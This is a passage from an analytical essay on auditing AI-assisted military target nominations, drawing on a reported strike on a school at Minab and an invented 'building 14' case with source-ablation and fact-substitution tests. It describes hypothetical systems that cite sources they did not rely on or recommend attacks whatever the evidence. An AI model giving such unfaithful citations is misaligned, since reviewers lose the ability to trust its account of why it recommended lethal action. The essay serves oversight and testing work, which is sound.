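Most of this evidence comes from anonymous officials. In its published conclusions, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by 23 October 2026, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described the role of AI as unresolved. The headline gives a retired general's opinion, not a finding. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon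 would withhold the results until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

### A faithful citation to a false entry

Suppose, for illustration, that a language model had written "This site is a Revolutionary Guard facility" and cited the database entry. If the model took the claim from the entry, the citation would be faithful, but the claim would still be false because the building was a school.

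Such a model would also pass a value-substitution test, because it would write "school" if a tester changed the entry to "school". A model that instead recognized the place from the school's website, which it might have seen in training, would correctly contradict the entry but fail the test for answering from memory.

The remedy for this kind of error is to check the source against current evidence. Making models follow their documents more closely cannot prevent it. A faithful citation makes the check easier, because it shows the reviewer which entry the claim depends on.

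### An invented nomination

An invented case shows what a tester could learn from a nomination with several sources. A system has to judge whether building 14 in some town is a command post. It has retrieved three items:

- a patrol report from last week, which describes officers arriving every morning and new aerials on the roof;
- an intercept from yesterday, in which someone orders a courier to "headquarters by the water tower", where building 14 stands;
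- a database entry, last reviewed six years ago, which lists building 14 as a brigade command post.

The system writes "This building is a command post", cites all three and recommends an attack.

Only the database entry states the conclusion. The patrol report and the intercept support it by inference, so an entailment check that tests one source at a time might reject both, even though an experienced analyst would find them useful.

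The tester first saves the retrieved items so that a new search can't replace them, then reruns the system with every combination of those items to see what the recommendation depends on. Three sources give 2³ = 8 combinations. The table shows how three different systems might respond.

| Sources supplied | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Recommends | Recommends | Recommends |
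| Intercept and entry | Recommends | Recommends | Recommends |
| Report and entry | Recommends | Recommends | Recommends |
| Report and intercept | Declines | Recommends | Recommends |
| Report only | Declines | Declines | Recommends |
| Intercept only | Declines | Declines | Recommends |
| Entry only | Recommends | Declines | Recommends |
| None | Declines | Declines | Recommends |

System A recommends the attack whenever it has the six-year-old database entry and never without it. The two newer citations make that entry look as if recent evidence had confirmed it.

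System B needs any two of the three sources, so removing just one changes nothing. A tester who removed sources only one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

System C recommends the attack whatever sources it has. It may have learned about the building in training, or the question may have suggested the answer, for instance by asking why building 14 is a valid target. It may also recommend attacking almost any building, which the tester can check by asking about a well-known bakery. Even so, System C may have used its sources in the original run without needing them.

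If removing any one of the three sources is enough to stop the recommendation, the recommendation depends on all three. If removing a source makes the system more confident, that source counted against the nomination, and citing it as support is misleading.

### Changing a fact in each source

The tester now restores all three sources and changes the entry from "brigade command post" to "primary school". The system could respond in several ways.

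| Reply | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Command post, citing all three | The changed fact had no visible effect, and the citation to the entry is now wrong |
| Command post, citing only the report and the intercept | The change affected the citations, but the reader doesn't learn that the sources conflict |
| Command post, with a warning that the database lists a school | The model took account of the entry and gave the other sources more weight |
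| No recommendation | The fact in the entry affected the judgment |
| Primary school, citing the entry | The model followed the entry over the two newer sources |

The warning is the most useful reply for a reviewer, whether or not the model weighed the evidence well. The first reply is the most worrying because it suggests that the system cites the entry only because it contains the words "building 14".

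The patrol report might now describe nurses arriving every morning and ambulances outside. The same interpretations apply, but an unchanged recommendation would be more serious, because the building could be a hospital with special legal protection. If the intercept instead places the headquarters by the railway station, it no longer supports building 14 and is weak evidence for another site. The system could reasonably keep its recommendation based on the other two sources, but it should stop citing the intercept.

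If the tester changes all three sources to describe a school and the system still recommends an attack, it is behaving like System C.

### Why a judgment is harder to test than a date

In the laboratory, a program only had to check whether the model gave the old date or the new one. A recommendation can't be tested that simply, because it can be correct to keep the recommendation after losing a source.

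Suppose one in ten comparable buildings is a command post, so the odds that this one is start at 1 to 9. The patrol report multiplies the odds by 6, the intercept by 4 and the database entry by 5, and the three are independent. If the database entry lists the building as a school, it divides the odds by 20 instead.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability of a command post |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 120:9 | 93% |
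| Without the patrol report | 20:9 | 69% |
| Without the intercept | 30:9 | 77% |
| Without the database entry | 24:9 | 73% |
| Entry changed to "primary school" | 1.2:9 | 12% |

If a commander requires 90% certainty, the system should drop the recommendation when any source is removed. At 75%, it should keep the recommendation without the intercept, even though the intercept quadrupled the odds. An unchanged recommendation therefore doesn't show that the system ignored the removed source.

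Changing the entry to "primary school" gives a clearer result because it leaves a probability of 12%. No sensible threshold would accept that, so a system that still recommends the attack has failed. For judgments of this kind, changing a fact will often reveal more than removing a source. But as in the laboratory tests, the change creates a conflict that wasn't there before, so the result may not show how the system reached its original answer.

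Analysts would have to agree in advance on how each change should affect the recommendation. Otherwise they could explain away almost any result.

A tester would also have to run each combination many times, because commercial models can respond differently to identical input. Testing all eight combinations 20 times each would take 160 runs. A fall from 20 recommendations in 20 runs to 11 would be good evidence that the missing source matters, but a fall to 19 could easily be due to chance.

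The experiments also used plain text, while a nomination may rely on image detections, coordinates and the output of other software, and people may edit the text between steps. A genuine, recent source can still describe the wrong building, just as the medical evidence was about the wrong drug.

### Four citations in one nomination

Small error rates add up when a nomination has several citations. In the value-substitution tests, the six models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of scored cases. Suppose each of four citations independently had one of those chances of pointing to a source the model didn't use. The share of nominations with at least one unused source would be

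1 − (1 − 0.012)⁴ = 4.7%, or about 5%, and

1 − (1 − 0.157)⁴ = 49.5%, or about 50%.

This calculation is not an estimate for Maven or any other fielded system. The rates come from small open models answering questions about dates and other numbers, and some of the answers from memory had no citation.

The assumption of independence also matters, because a model that already has an answer for what a building is may ignore all four sources at once. If the failures always came together, the higher rate would affect only 15.7% of nominations, but in each of them none of the cited sources would have shaped the claim. If two failures never occurred in the same nomination, 62.8% would contain one unused source. If failures were independent, all four sources would be unused in only about one nomination in 1,600. The share of nominations with at least one unused source is therefore a poor guide to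 how often the most serious case occurs, in which all four are unused.

The chance of an unsupported claim also rises with the number of citations. The best model in the audit of 14 research models passed the factual check on 76.8% of its citations. At that rate, and again assuming that citations fail independently, about 65% of answers with four citations would contain at least one that failed, which reviewers can find by reading the cited source.

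### What a reviewer can settle

For building 14, the questions divide as follows.

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the patrol report describe officers and aerials at building 14? | Reading the report |
| When did someone last review the database entry? | Reading the entry |
| Do the report and the entry rely on the same informant? | Reading their source notes, if the reviewer has access |
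| Would the system recommend the attack without the entry? | Rerunning the system |
| Does the system cite the entry whatever it contains? | Rerunning the system with a changed entry |
| Is the building a command post today? | New evidence, such as a recent image |

Reading should come first because it is quick and catches the most obvious errors. In the experiment on checking answers, people took about 33 seconds to check a detail against short passages. At that speed, checking four citations would take a little over two minutes, nearly half of the five minutes per target that Sankar's claim implies.

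Checking every citation in 5,000 nominations a day would take about 183 hours, or 23 people on eight-hour shifts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. Adding the checkers would more than double such a team, to 43 people, which is still far fewer than 2,000. The estimate uses the speed at which members of the public read popular science, and intelligence sources may take much longer. Still, it suggests that an army could have people read the sources by giving up a small part of the labour it had saved.

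Reruns suit audits and investigations better than routine approval, because each nomination needs many of them and someone has to interpret the results. They are also impossible unless the system has kept the right records:

- the question and every instruction the model received;
- the full retrieved set, in its original order and wording, including items the answer didn't cite;
- the exact model version and the settings that control randomness;
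- any outputs from other software that the model received;
- the model's original answer, any later edits, the warnings that staff saw and the name of whoever approved the target.

A link to a live database isn't enough to reproduce a recommendation. After a mistaken strike, staff would presumably correct the entry, and a rerun that used the corrected entry might no longer recommend the target. A rerun also requires the original model. If the Pentagon removes Claude from Maven without keeping a working copy of the version it used, nobody will be able to repeat a recommendation that Claude helped produce.

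Even complete records of this kind would leave out anything the system couldn't search. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab was in an unconnected system, so it would not have been in any retrieved set. If a language model did help assess that site, investigators could add the note to the saved inputs and run the model again. If the recommendation changed, that would suggest that connecting the two systems might have prevented the strike. Connecting them would not have been enough if the recommendation stayed the same.
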